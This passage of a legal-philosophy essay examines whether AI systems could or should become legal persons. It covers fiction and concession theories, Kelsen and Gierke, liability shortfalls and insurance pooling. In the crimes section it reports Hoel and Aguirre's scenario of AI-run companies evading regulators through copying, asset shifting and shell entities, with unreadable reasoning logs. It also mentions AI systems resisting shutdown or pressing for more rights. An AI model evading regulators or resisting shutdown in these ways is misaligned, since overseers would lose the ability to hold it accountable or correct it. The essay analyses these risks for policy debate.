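Step 5 is similarly ambiguous. It might mean that the legislature has the legal power to decide, or that there is nothing to guide its decision. A legislature also has the power to set a speed limit of ninety miles an hour outside a school, but there are clear reasons not to. Chesterman makes this distinction about AI when he says that most legal systems could create a new category of legal persons, but that the usual arguments do not show that they should.

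He separates two kinds of reason for a grant. Instrumental reasons concern what the grant would do for everyone else, such as providing someone to blame when an AI causes harm or someone to own what it creates. Inherent reasons concern what the AI itself deserves. The two require different evidence. When a legislature considers giving the delivery software a fund to pay for scraped cars, it doesn't matter that the software feels nothing, and when it considers the petition against deletion, the company's accident insurance is irrelevant.

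Chesterman complains that writers often present an instrumental argument while relying on an inherent one. Proposals to punish "robot criminals", for example, seem to hold humanoid machines to a higher standard than household appliances, although he sees no principled reason for the difference. He thinks the gaps in liability are often overstated, and that a grant would mainly benefit producers and users, who would escape some of their present liability. He also offers a more speculative instrumental reason for a grant, as a thought experiment. Bringing AI systems into the legal order early might encourage a later, much more capable system to adopt values compatible with human ones, though he says there is no guarantee that it would.

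On the inherent case for AI personality, Chesterman argues in the 2026 chapter that no AI system has yet shown evidence of consciousness. But he does not rule out personality forever, and he compares refusing to recognise a conscious machine to past exclusions justified by ignorance or prejudice. That comparison would make no sense if legislative will were the only standard.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant also treat the decision as one that a legislature can get wrong. They start from the purpose of a legal system, which they say is to advance the material interests of the persons it recognises and to enforce important moral rights and duties. When equally important rights conflict, they think it should prefer those of human beings, a position they openly describe as speciesism.

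They see no moral need to grant AI legal personality. People do not agree on what gives a being moral rights, and in 2017 it was not generally accepted that robots passed any plausible test. No one has to build a machine that would pass, and governments could ban humanlike AI, as they might ban human cloning, or restrict it to small individual projects. They think that even if a robot did have moral rights, legislators would still have to check whether giving it legal rights would conflict with the rights of existing persons.

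Their main worry is that people would use robots to avoid liability. They compare this to the collapse of the International Tin Council, an organisation through which states tried to control the world tin market. The Council borrowed heavily and could not repay its debts when the price of tin fell. When its creditors sued the member states in England, the House of Lords held in 1989 that the debts were the Council's alone. Courts can sometimes look behind an artificial person and hold the people who control it liable, but they rarely do, and no precedent covered an organisation of this kind. A manufacturer could similarly give its riskiest work to a robot with no money.

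They see a further danger in autonomous robots, which might have no human controller for a court to pursue, and it is unclear who would speak for such a robot in a dispute. The law could require its maker to put money in an account, but the money could run out. A human being who cannot pay can still apologise or go to prison, but neither would mean much for a robot. Judges would also have to work out how each existing rule applied to a robot, and the parties would contest every answer. The United Nations waited about half a century after the 1949 opinion for confirmation that it could be responsible for its own breaches, and there is still no reliable way to sue it.

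These are good reasons to reject a bill that simply declares AI systems to be persons, but they are weaker support for the paper's conclusion that AI should never become a person in law. A statute could make a robot's owner liable for its unpaid debts, which would deal with much of the Tin Council problem, and the paper concedes that very careful planning might make robots accountable. Company law also tolerates some shifting of risk because, as Chesterman notes, this encourages people to invest. A legislature would have to ask what the public would gain from protecting the makers of robots in the same way.

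Solum had already considered possible gains in 1992, using the example of a trustee, who manages property for another person's benefit. At first a program helps a human trustee invest and pay the beneficiaries. Later it invests better than she does, and people who set up trusts begin to require her to follow its advice. Eventually someone wants to leave her out, to save her fee or because human trustees sometimes steal. That would be a practical reason for the law to let the program hold the property itself.

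Solum considers two objections. The program might be unable to compensate the trust for its mistakes, and it might not know what to do when something unexpected happened, such as a lawsuit. On the second, he says the law should not accept a program that would leave a trust helpless in such a case. One solution is to have a human ready to take over. Solum rejects the view that this person would be the real trustee all along. If a friend manages a family's trust for years, with a lawyer due to replace him if trouble arises, and none does, the friend is the trustee throughout. Solum thinks the legal test for this purpose should be whether the AI can do the job, regardless of whether it has an inner life.

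An AI's inner life does matter in Solum's other example, where an AI seeks constitutional rights for its own sake. Opponents might say that it is not human, that it lacks something essential such as consciousness or feelings, or that it belongs to whoever made it. Solum finds the last objection circular, because whether anyone may own an AI depends on whether it ought to be a person. Making the AI does not settle that question. Parents do not own the children they make, and scientists who assembled a person from raw chemicals would not own that person either.

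On consciousness, he thinks judges and juries would be sceptical at first but might change their minds if they dealt every day with AIs that seemed to understand them. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay adapted from a 2026 book against AI personhood, criticises this line of thought. It argues that treating a chess program as if it wanted to win can be useful, but does not show that the program wants anything, still less that the law owes it something. The essay contrasts such arguments with Christopher Stone's 1972 proposal to give legal rights to trees and rivers, which it interprets as a way for people to act on their own environmental values.

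The criticism is sound against arguments that infer what the law must do from how people treat AI, but it is less fair to Solum, who was partly predicting how juries would behave. He also says that convincing behaviour is not conclusive, and that if scientists understood consciousness and found that an AI had only been imitating it, that would probably decide the matter. He expected the answer to come from everyday experience with capable AI and from well-confirmed theories of the human mind, and in 1992 he had neither. Conversation with chatbots is now ordinary, but Chesterman observes that people do not yet understand consciousness even in themselves. A legislature that received the software's petition today would have plenty of evidence about how the software behaves but very little about whether deletion would be bad for it.

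## Whether human personhood is also a grant

The argument about AI begins by distinguishing a newborn girl, who is a legal person because she is human, from a delivery company, which is one only because the state has made it one. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen (1881–1973) thought that the law makes both of them legal persons. Otto von Gierke rejected the distinction for the opposite reason, because he thought that guilds and towns, like the girl, are persons before the law deals with them.

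### Kelsen on the natural person

Kelsen wanted to describe law without borrowing from biology or morals. In *Teoría pura del Derecho*, the Spanish edition of his *Pure Theory of Law*, he starts from the ordinary remark that a person "holds" rights and duties. A company holds rights although it is not a human being. He argues that if a woman holds rights in the same sense, the holder must be something she and the company have in common, so it cannot be the woman herself.

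Kelsen answers that rights and duties have no separate holder. A legal person is a set of rights and duties that lawyers speak of as one thing, just as a tree is its trunk, branches and leaves and not a further thing in addition to them. Suppose a baker owns an oven, owes a month's rent and may vote. The legal person is the ownership, the debt and the vote taken together, not the living human being. These belong together because they all concern what one human being may or must do. A company's rights and duties belong together because its constitution determines whose acts count as the company's. Kelsen concludes that the natural person is as much a legal construction as the artificial one.

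Part of this argument is weak, because a company and a woman could both hold rights even if they are entirely different kinds of holder. Kelsen has a stronger argument in the case of slaves, who already made difficulties for Savigny because they were human but had no legal personality. Pizzetti (2025), in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, adds that Roman law withheld the status of person from babies born before the seventh month of pregnancy. Legal systems have also given people only part of the status. Kurki notes that slaves in the United States could not make enforceable contracts, but were liable under criminal law and could appeal against convictions. Until 1854, France imposed "civil death" on some convicts, whose property passed to their heirs as if they had died. A human being's legal status evidently depends on legal rules.

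If human personhood is also a grant, the fiction theory can no longer contrast natural persons with artificial ones. A human being's legal personality is as artificial as a company's, and Savigny's claim that the original person is the human being becomes a moral view about whom the law ought to protect. Kelsen suspected a political motive behind the older view that people are persons before the law makes them so. If people are persons, and therefore owners, before any legislature acts, then a legislature that abolishes private property is violating the law and not just changing it. He thought this idea became more useful to property owners once democratic parliaments could rewrite the law. That may explain why the idea was popular, but it does not show that it is wrong.

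Calling human personality a "grant" nevertheless goes further than Kelsen's argument. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), he allows that custom can make law even when nobody intends it to. English adults did not become legal persons through a statute or charter, so their status can depend on law even though no official conferred it. A concession theorist could broaden "grant" to include custom, but the broader definition would also cover Savigny's ancient towns, and the theory would no longer require an act of the state.

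Kelsen's account of what a person is does not reserve the status for human beings, which removes one possible obstacle to personality for AI systems. An AI system still has no personality today, because no statute or custom gives it rights and duties. According to Beran's *The Person at Law from the Point of View of Pure Legal Science*, František Weyr, a Czech jurist of Kelsen's school, held that a legal system can attach personality to any part of the world, or even to something imaginary. Buocz and Eisenberger (2022), in *Demystifying Legal Personhood for Non-Human Entities*, consider minimal theories like Kelsen's particularly suitable for judging proposals about personhood for rivers and robots.

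On Kelsen's theory, an AI person would be less remarkable than it sounds. He thought rights and duties always concern human conduct, so even a company's debts are duties of particular people. A statute that made software the owner of a van would be a short way of regulating what people may do with the van. Kelsen also held that if having a right just means that someone else has a duty towards you, a protected tree has rights in the same sense as a creditor. A ban on deleting the software would give it a right only in that sense.

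### Taking personality away

Kelsen's view has a serious drawback. He held that law can have any content and that a conflict with morality does not make it invalid. Suppose a parliament followed every rule for making statutes and passed one that barred left-handed people from owning property, suing or marrying. The statute would be monstrous, but on Kelsen's account it would be valid. A constitution might forbid it, but whoever had the power to amend the constitution could remove the ban first.

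Jurists have seriously proposed denying legal personality to some human beings. In 1935 Karl Larenz suggested replacing the opening rule of the German Civil Code, that every human being has legal capacity from birth, with one confined to people of German blood. Kelsen, who came from a Jewish family and had lost his chair at Cologne in 1933, did not regard legal validity as moral approval. His followers can argue that admitting a wicked statute is law makes it easier to see what needs repealing. Gustav Radbruch, a former German justice minister, disagreed. He argued in 1946 that a statute can be so unjust that it is not law at all. If he was right, a parliament that stripped human beings of legal personality would be making a legal mistake as well as a moral one.

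### The right to recognition

Article 6 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) gives everyone the right to recognition as a person before the law. Article 16 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) repeats this almost word for word and binds the states that have joined. Under Article 4, those states may not suspend the right even in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

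The word "recognition" fits badly with the idea of a grant, and Pizzetti reads Articles 1 and 6 of the Declaration as presupposing a status that all human beings share. Some national codes are more explicit. Section 16 of the Austrian Civil Code provides that every human being has innate rights, evident to reason, and that the law must therefore regard each one as a person. Beran quotes a similar clause from the modern Czech code, which also derives personality from innate rights.

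Kelsen could reply that these are all enacted texts. On his account, Article 16 is a rule that states made by treaty, and it gives everyone a right that no single parliament can repeal. This makes his theory much less dangerous in practice, because a state party that stripped left-handed people of their personality would break international law. It could not easily withdraw from the Covenant either. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 1997, the UN Secretary-General replied that this would require the agreement of every other party. Still, states could abolish this status if they all agreed, so it is weaker than the "innate" rights of the Austrian code.

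The wording cannot settle the dispute, since drafters who were mistaken about where human personality comes from could have chosen the same word. The fiction theorist could still use it to restore the contrast. The girl and the company both need legal rules before they can own anything, but the state owes her those rules and does not owe any company its existence. Human beings, unlike companies, are then persons as of right. AI systems fall outside the texts in either case, because Article 1 of the Declaration refers to "human beings" and the Covenant's preamble to the "human family".

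### Gierke's real groups

Gierke's *Das Wesen der menschlichen Verbände* (1902), his address on becoming rector of Berlin University, argues against the idea that only individual human beings are real persons. His sharpest example is the state. If every artificial person is a fiction, so is the state, and a fiction has the final claim on the property and lives of real people. The king would then be guardian to something as incapable as a madman, and the empire's highest court would give judgment in the name of something unreal.

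The example also creates a difficulty for the concession theory. If every artificial person needs a grant from the state, it is unclear who granted the state its own personality. Savigny avoided the problem by exempting the state, and Kelsen by treating the state as another name for the legal order, which needs no separate creator.

Gierke argues from the law to the reality of groups. He observes that jurists had tried and failed to do without group persons, which suggests to him that these persons are more than illusions. He then supposes, explicitly as a hypothesis, that the law reflects reality when it treats a guild as a person, and asks what the guild must be like. Like an individual, it must be a living unity of body and mind that can will something and carry it out. Unlike an individual, it must also have parts that rules can govern, as when a guild settles who votes and who presides.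 No one can make such rules for a person's heart and lungs. If groups really are like this, the law gives them only a status that matches their nature when it recognizes them as persons.

Gierke knew that comparing a group with a living body could mislead. He said the comparison could illustrate but not explain, and he mocked theorists who tried to match every part of the body to something in the state and decided that the foreign minister was its nose.

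A board of directors is a more modest example of a group with a view of its own. Suppose the delivery company will buy a second van only if it needs one and can afford it. Anna thinks both conditions hold. Ben thinks the company needs the van but cannot afford it, and Clara thinks it can afford the van but does not need it. The board votes on each condition separately, finds a majority for both, and buys the van, although two of its three members think it should not. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use cases like this to argue that a group's attitudes can differ from those of most of its members.

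The fiction theorist can reply that Gierke's inference depends on his hypothesis, since the law may need a single owner for the guild's hall even if the guild has no mind. Kelsen adds that a group acts only when its rules attribute some particular human being's act to it. He thinks anyone who infers a superhuman organism from this has mistaken a figure of speech for a thing. On his view, the board's purchase is just the result of three people following a voting rule.

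Gierke's theory also has trouble with a smuggling ring, which may have a leader, rules, shared funds and as much of a common will as any guild, yet the law does not treat it as an owner. Gierke might answer that the law punishes bad groups as it punishes bad people, but a convicted smuggler can still own his house, while the ring never legally owned anything. So either the law has failed to recognise a real person, or being an organised group is not enough to make something a person.

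### What an AI would have to be

The delivery software is not a group, because it has no members. Since a developer built it for a purpose, it is a little more like what Gierke calls an institution. In *Das Recht der Verbandspersönlichkeit*, a chapter of his treatise on German private law, he distinguishes corporations, whose personality comes from within, from institutions, whose personality comes from outside. He describes a corporation's soul as its common will and an institution's soul as its founder's will. But on this analogy the will would be the developer's, and Gierke's institutions still work through a succession of people.

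An advocate for AI would do better to compare the software with an individual and apply the test from the 1902 address. The ability to act is the easiest part to show, since the software already accepts orders and steers the van. Unity is harder, because if the developer runs four hundred copies for different companies, the advocate has to decide whether the person is one copy, all of them, or the stored program. The will would have to be the software's own, not just its developer's aims carried out skillfully. Gierke also required life, though he cannot have meant strictly biological life, because he attributed it to guilds and states.

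If a voting procedure is enough to give a board a view of its own, it is hard to see why a procedure running on a computer could never be enough. Someone who finds that conclusion absurd has a reason to doubt that the board's procedure was enough, or to say that it worked only because the directors had minds.

Even an AI that passed Gierke's test would probably not be a legal person yet. Gierke says that existing law treats organised groups as persons in so far as it fully recognises them, so it may leave some unrecognised. His argument is therefore grounds for complaining that the law does not match the facts, but not for concluding that the software owns the van today.

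### An AI with interests of its own

Suppose researchers established that deletion would harm the software, much as pain harms a dog. Kurki describes two theories of rights. On the will theory, having a right means controlling someone else's duty, as a lender can demand repayment or waive it. On the interest theory, it means that someone else's duty serves your interests. Many supporters of the will theory deny that animals can hold rights. The interest theory easily covers an animal that can suffer, and it would cover this software too. But both theories require a duty, and no current rule obliges the company to keep the software running for its own sake.

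A concession theorist could therefore still say, correctly, that the software had no legal personality. Concession theory does not address whether the legislature owed the software that status, because it is about who has the power to create legal persons.

The fact that an AI has no legal personality until the state grants it does not settle whether it has a claim to a grant, though people can easily mistake this silence for a "no". In 1850 a lawyer in South Carolina could truthfully have told an enslaved woman that the law did not let her own a house, but it did not follow that the law owed her nothing. The example shows only that the inference from having no personality to having no claim to it is invalid, not that AI systems resemble enslaved people. The inference would be equally invalid for an AI whose interests turned out to be trivial.

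To reach a "no", the concession theorist needs another premise, for example that states owe personality only to human beings, or that no AI has interests that matter. Savigny's version of the fiction theory offers one, that law exists for the sake of human moral freedom. A critic can then ask why freedom should count and suffering should not, and the concession theorist cannot answer by pointing to the state's power to grant personality. Kurki separates what can be a legal person from what should be one. Someone can thus agree with Kelsen that legal persons are constructions and still think the law should construct one wherever a being has interests that need protection.

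### Embryos and AI in Idaho and Utah

Idaho and Utah have both refused personhood to AI by statute, and both protect human embryos under their criminal law. In *Legal Personhood of Potential People* (California Law Review Online, 2025), Sital Kalantry examined whether their legislators had consistent reasons. She studied the legislative record and questioned a legislator from each state. Idaho senator Tammy Nichols replied through her office that natural rights come from human dignity and the Creator, "not algorithms". Utah representative Walt Brooks, whom Kalantry interviewed, thought that AI might eventually show human-like features without being a person, but that "pre-birth entities are persons". Kalantry infers that both states use genetics as the test, entitling all genetic human beings, and only them, to personhood. She objects that both states also treat companies as legal persons.

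The fiction theory lets the legislators answer that human beings are entitled to personality, that companies have it because the state finds it useful, and that AI has neither the entitlement nor the grant. This position is consistent unless they also claim that only human beings can be legal persons, since companies are not human beings. Brooks came close to that claim when he told the Utah House that "a person is a person, and a tree is not". Legislators who accept usefulness as a reason to grant personality to companies also have to explain why it could never be a reason to grant it to AI. Nichols gave this kind of explanation when she warned of confusion in courts and contracts.

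Kalantry's comparison based on potential is weaker. She argues that if embryos deserve personhood because they can become people, the same logic covers AI, which some expect to share human characteristics one day. But an embryo remains the same organism as it develops, whereas a different product will probably replace today's delivery software. The argument also doesn't apply to legislators who rely on genes rather than potential.

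The embryo's status is also narrower than the word "personhood" suggests. Idaho's definition of murder covers the killing of an embryo, and so does Utah's homicide law, although Utah allows abortion up to eighteen weeks. These rules protect embryos from some kinds of killing but do not let them own property or enter contracts.

The comparison supports Kelsen on one point, since even legislators who believe they are only recognising human persons have to decide when that recognition begins. In German law, legal capacity begins at the completion of birth, while Idaho's abortion statute counts an organism as an unborn child from fertilisation.

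Kalantry prefers a test that the law professor Jessica Berg proposed in 2007. Berg defines natural persons as human beings who have been born alive. Anything else can qualify as an artificial person if it has morally relevant interests, such as an interest in not suffering, or if granting it legal personality would benefit natural persons and society. Companies qualify because they provide such benefits. Berg thinks embryos do not qualify, because they cannot suffer and treating them as persons would restrict access to abortion and fertility treatment. Opponents of abortion would dispute how she weighs these interests.

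Kalantry concludes that AI does not qualify either, because it is not conscious and because its personality could shield developers from liability. She supports the first claim partly by describing AI as limited to specialised tasks. That description is out of date, but a wide range of abilities would not show that an AI can suffer. If good evidence of suffering appeared, legislators applying Berg's test would have to reconsider the question, but those who accepted Nichols's appeal to natural rights would not, since no discovery about an AI's experience could make it human.

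## Who would act and answer for an AI with granted personhood

Savigny's juristic person could own land but could not sign a lease, so human beings had to act for it. The delivery software, by contrast, already accepts orders, sets prices and steers the van, but it has no legal capacity to own the van or owe money. A legislature could supply that capacity by making the software an artificial person, but it would still have to settle which acts count as the software's, who represents it when it is offline, and who pays when its money runs out.

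### Contracts

A director can usually commit a company to a contract, but an outsider usually cannot. A statute that made an AI system a person would need a similar rule about whose acts count, because a developer might run hundreds of copies and replace the model every few months. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, count it as an advantage of artificial personality that lawmakers can stipulate the answer without working out whether an updated model is still the same individual. A statute could, for example, define the person as whatever runs under a certain registration number and make any message signed with a certain digital key binding on it. The person's existing contracts would then remain in force if the developer replaced the model.

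A contract's validity can also depend on what the parties knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades in which a program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the exchange. The program only followed fixed instructions, so the court asked what its programmer had known and expected. If the software were itself the seller and had learned its pricing from experience, the programmer would be a separate person whose knowledge might tell the court little. The legislature would have to specify whose knowledge counts, or whether the software's own records count.

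The software would still need a human representative for some purposes. If the bakery sued it over a late payment and the developer took it offline the next day, someone would have to receive the court papers and instruct a lawyer. Solum's standby trustee would do this well enough if the developer did not choose the trustee. Unlike a guardian, who can only decide for a child, a developer can rewrite the software so that it decides differently. The software's creditors would have as much reason to worry about that as its supporters would.

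### A device for groups of humans

Alexander and her co-authors, two lawyers and a philosopher, doubt that an AI system could itself be an artificial person. Without relying on any claim that AI is conscious, they ask which classification of future AI systems would best keep the law coherent, meaning free of arbitrary or contradictory rules. The law could keep treating AI systems as objects, create "fictional persons" (their term for artificial persons such as companies), or recognise some AI systems as non-fictional persons, the status human beings have.

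They think today's systems should remain objects, because existing rules on defective products and copyright can be applied to them, though with some strain. They expect bigger problems with humanlike machines that people want to marry, name in their wills or set free. An object cannot consent to a marriage or inherit a house. If a legislature let people marry robots but still treated them as objects, a robot spouse could not sign an adopted child up for a school trip.

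Artificial personality would solve part of this problem, and lawmakers could choose the new person's rights to suit public policy. Alexander and colleagues also see a possible benefit for safety. Two researchers offered Anthropic's model Claude financial incentives and paid them by donating to a charity Claude picked. Such offers might work more reliably if Claude could hold assets in its own name.

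Their main objection, the "non-identity problem", rests on their view that an artificial person is a device that lets the law treat a group of humans as one person. Incorporation gives certain existing people special roles, and these people supply the new person's will and ability to act. If Grandpa incorporates his art supply business, a court can dissolve the business without dissolving him. He can control the business because he is already a person. If a legislature created a company for an AI system, the system would still be an object, with no right to control the company.

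They also object that the state can change or withdraw an artificial person's rights, and that courts can sometimes disregard its legal personality and pursue the people behind it. That is acceptable for a business, but it would give an AI poor protection against being owned. They remark that the answer to slavery was to free the slaves, not to create companies with controlling interests in them. Their other objection is that artificial persons lack some of the rights that advocates for AI might want, such as the vote, and giving votes to companies would give extra votes to whoever runs them.

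For a small class of advanced systems, they tentatively prefer "legal identity", the status that a birth certificate records for human beings. A qualifying system would receive an "existence certificate", ideally under rules agreed through the United Nations, and would have basic rights that no state could freely revoke, including rights to continued existence and freedom from slavery. A manufacturer could still be liable for the system's acts, as employers are for their employees'. A safety regulator could still pause the system, since software can restart unharmed.

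The hardest part would be deciding which systems qualify. Alexander and colleagues compare this to the 1951 Refugee Convention, whose drafters disagreed deeply about who counts as a refugee but still agreed on a definition that officials could apply. This is encouraging about the prospects for writing a definition, but AI systems, unlike refugees, can be copied. Hoel points out that if each copy had a vote, AI systems would soon outnumber human voters. Alexander and colleagues treat voting as a further right that depends on citizenship, which postpones this difficulty. A right to continued existence raises it again, because somebody would have to preserve every copy.

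The paper's non-identity problem bears most directly on the concession theory. Alexander and colleagues say it is incoherent to declare something a person without appointing others to act for it. If so, no legislature can create an artificial person that lacks such representatives. As an example, they cite New Zealand's Whanganui River, where they identify the legal person with bodies of Māori and government representatives, not with the river. Their reading may be better philosophy, but it doesn't match the 2017 statute, which describes a living whole that includes the river, declares that whole to be a legal person, and separately creates an office, held by two people, to act for it.

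Roman law offers a closer test. When a man had died and no heir had yet accepted his property, jurists treated the inheritance for many purposes as if it were an owner. It could acquire things through a slave who was part of it. The slave was not a legal person, and nobody had appointed him to represent the estate, yet his dealings counted as the estate's. The example shows that a legal system can let an artificial owner act through something it owns, though not that software can act in the same sense as the slave, who was a human being with a will. A statute could give the delivery software's messages the same legal effect as the slave's dealings.

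Part of the objection still holds. The artificial person would be a legal position made up of the van, the account and the debts, and the software would act for it. This makes no difference to the bakery, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to protect the software, because the state could dissolve the person and leave the software running, or the developer could delete the software and leave the person in existence with a different program. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that shutting down an AI-run company raises no conflict of rights, since governments may dissolve the companies they create. But a dissolution order does not stop a program on a server abroad, so a regulator would also need power over the machine.

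### A loss of £1,000,000

Suppose the legislature makes the delivery software an artificial person with £100,000 in assets. The software exceeds a charging limit, and the van catches fire and destroys a warehouse worth £1,000,000. A court finds it liable. The software's assets cover a tenth of the loss, and who bears the other £900,000 depends on how the statute is written.

| Arrangement | From the software's assets | Who bears the other £900,000 |
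|---|---|---|
| Full separation | £100,000 | The warehouse owner, or the owner's own fire insurer |
| Compulsory insurance for losses above £100,000 | £100,000 | The liability insurer, which spreads the cost through premiums |
| Recourse to the software's owner | £100,000 | The software's owner, as far as the owner can pay |

Under full separation, nobody else is liable for the software's debts. The warehouse owner may receive even less than the table shows, because other creditors share the software's assets. If the software also owes the bakery £25,000, the two claims total £1,025,000 and each creditor gets about 9.8 pence in the pound. The warehouse owner receives £97,561 and the bakery £2,439.

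Separation also weakens the incentive to prevent the fire. Suppose the fire had a one in ten chance of happening, and a £50,000 repair would have prevented it. The repair would have avoided an expected loss of £100,000, so it was worth making. But whoever put up the software's £100,000 could lose no more than that, so their expected loss was only £10,000 and they would save money by skipping the repair.

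With compulsory insurance, the warehouse owner recovers the full loss if the policy is large enough. If the statute required only £500,000 of cover, the owner would still be £400,000 short. An insurer that can check the charging system will lower the premium after the repair, which gives the operator a reason to make it. If the insurer cannot check the system, careful and careless operators will pay the same premium.

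Under recourse, the victim can claim the shortfall from the owner. This assumes that the software has an owner, which a statute that made it a person might deny, so the legislature would do better to name the developer or operator. Whoever is named must also be able to pay. If the shortfall is £900,000 and the owner is a company with £300,000, the victim bears the other £600,000. Argentina's draft law deals with this by requiring a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*. The victim would still bear part of the loss if the person liable had less than £900,000.

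Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. The victim still has to prove the rest of the case, for example that the defendant was careless.

A separate fund may still be useful, especially where nobody can identify a responsible human. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personality as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can divide up to solve particular problems. One purpose is to give people who contract with AI systems an "individual" to hold to account. Under this approach, the legislature could give the software a fund and the duty to pay from it, keep the software's owner liable for the rest, and grant nothing more. The warehouse owner would keep every existing source of payment and gain another.

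### Many persons with the same defect

The insurance works by pooling risk. Suppose 2,000 such systems each have a one in a thousand chance every year of causing a £1,000,000 loss, of which the insurer pays £900,000. The insurer expects two losses a year, which cost it £1.8 million, so it can cover them by charging each system £900 plus a share of its expenses. But if all 2,000 run on one model and an update gives that model the charging fault, they could all cause fires in the same week. The insurer would then owe £1.8 billion and have £1.8 million in premiums.

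Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents an economic analysis of this problem by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. He treats AI personality as a grant of limited liability and asks when people would still have enough reason to take care. A shared defect defeats pooling and also makes the developer's precautions the most important ones. He finds that under current liability rules, the developer bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause.

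Zucca also worries that an owner could divide one business among many AI persons, because creating them would cost almost nothing. An owner with ten vans and £100,000 could create ten persons, each with one van and £10,000. The victim of any one accident could then recover at most £10,000 rather than £100,000. Requiring a minimum amount of capital for each person would not help much if the owner could decide how much of the business to put in each one.

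Business owners have long been able to limit their liability by dividing a business among several legal persons. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a taxi sued a man who allegedly ran his taxi business through ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court held that dividing the business was not enough by itself to make him personally liable, and left it to the legislature to raise the insurance minimum. AI persons would make this tactic cheaper, perhaps cheap enough to use a separate legal person for each vehicle.

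Zucca compares the result to a securitisation, in which a lender packages loans and sells them to investors. The developer is like the lender because it creates the risk and passes it on. The victims are like investors who never chose the investment and could not negotiate its price. In a securitisation, regulators require the lender to keep at least 5% of the risk. In the warehouse case, 5% of the unpaid loss would be £45,000. Zucca calculates that the developer would have to keep nearly all of the loss that operators cannot pay, and all of the harm if nobody can observe its safety work.

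Zucca also doubts that ordinary capital rules would solve the problem. Insurance regulators commonly require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in two hundred. A shared failure that happens once in five hundred years falls outside that standard, so a developer that made it half as likely might still have to hold the same amount of capital. He thinks limited liability for AI persons could still work if the law added together the liabilities of all AI persons under common control, made developers liable for defects in their models and required them to hold money to cover that liability, and judged capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by solvency.

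### Crimes, and companies with nobody to imprison

Savigny excluded juristic persons from criminal law, but modern courts regularly convict companies. They usually attribute an employee's or manager's intention to the company, and they can often punish that individual too. If an AI were a legal person, there might be no employee whose intention a court could attribute to it. Prosecutors would then have to prove the AI's intention from its records, or the legislature would have to create offences that do not require intention.

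Hoel and Aguirre examine these difficulties for AI-run companies without human control, which they call machine corporations. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports their argument that a machine corporation's intentions would lie in reasoning logs running to millions or even billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read. The worst punishment for such a company would be a fine or dissolution. If illegal dumping saves £60,000 and carries a one in five chance of a £200,000 fine, the expected fine is £40,000. The company would therefore gain £20,000 on average by dumping, whereas a human manager with the same figures would also have to consider the risk of prison.

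Hoel and Aguirre imagine thousands of machine corporations registered in the Marshall Islands and trading in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves its assets to sister companies and forms new companies to hold them. Human fraudsters use shell companies similarly, but investigators can look for the person who controls them or takes the profits. The scenario is therefore most worrying when no human controls the companies or profits from them. If someone does take the profits, existing criminal law may still apply to that person.

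They also think a limited grant would be hard to keep limited. People see human qualities in AI systems more readily than in companies, and AI systems can argue for their own rights. An AI running an American company could, for example, use the company's right to spend money on elections. Hoel says rights exist to give their holders freedom from control, so giving AI rights means losing control of it. This is truer of some rights than others. The right to own a van, subject to an owner's power to take it back, gives the software very little freedom, though Hoel expects AI systems to use almost any right to press for more.

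Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They regard basic private-law rights as a precondition for further regulation of highly capable AI, because an AI that can own property and rely on contracts has something to gain by cooperating and something to lose by breaking the law. The law professor Wulf Kaal makes a similar argument about reputation, summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kaal on Legal Rights for Intelligent Agents* (2026). An agent with a good record may accept a temporary pause rather than risk that record by resisting, but the prospect of an indefinite pause weakens, and can reverse, that incentive.

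Both sides are predicting how AI systems would respond to rights they have never had. A fine would deter the delivery software only if losing money changed what it did. If its developer had trained it to deliver bread on time above all else, taking its £100,000 would compensate the victim but would not make the next delivery safer. Retraining the software might make it safer, and a court could order the developer to do that without making the software a person.

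Hoel and Aguirre would require an identifiable person to be genuinely in charge of each company and answer for its conduct. They would also register AI agents, link each to a human supervisor, and ban reasoning that people cannot read. They acknowledge they have not worked out how to stop people from accepting money to pose as the responsible human, or how far one jurisdiction could restrict companies formed in another.

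*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives a more general reason for requiring a human, which is that responsibility for a company's conduct ultimately leads back to identifiable people. This also holds for some artificial persons that have no members. A foundation that runs a hospital has no shareholders or members, but it has a board, and a dishonest board member can be legally removed or prosecuted. An Indian temple idol has human managers. These examples support Hoel and Aguirre's proposal, which requires human control but not human ownership.

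But an artificial person can exist for a while with nobody in control. If every member of the hospital's board died in a plane crash, the foundation would still own the building, and a court or public authority could appoint a new board. The Roman inheritance also existed before any heir had taken charge. The law has good reason to require human control of artificial persons as a safeguard, but they can exist without continuous control.

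### Possibility and wisdom

*Folk Concepts and the Effective Regulation of New Technologies* (Lenaerts and Waltermann, 2024) distinguishes two views of what the law can do with AI. "Restrictivists" hold that something without consciousness, free will or similar qualities cannot be legally responsible. "Permissivists" hold that the law is a flexible tool and can make anything a legal person, which leaves open whether it should. The fiction and concession theories are permissive, and most of the objections above are compatible with them. An unpaid £900,000, a thousand thinly funded persons and a crime with nobody to imprison could all follow a valid grant of personhood, and they are reasons to refuse the grant or attach conditions to it.

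The non-identity problem is the exception, since Alexander and colleagues say that granting personhood without human delegates makes no sense. The Roman inheritance suggests that they are too strict. Even if they are right, the legislature could still create an artificial person with human officers and let the software do nearly all of the work.

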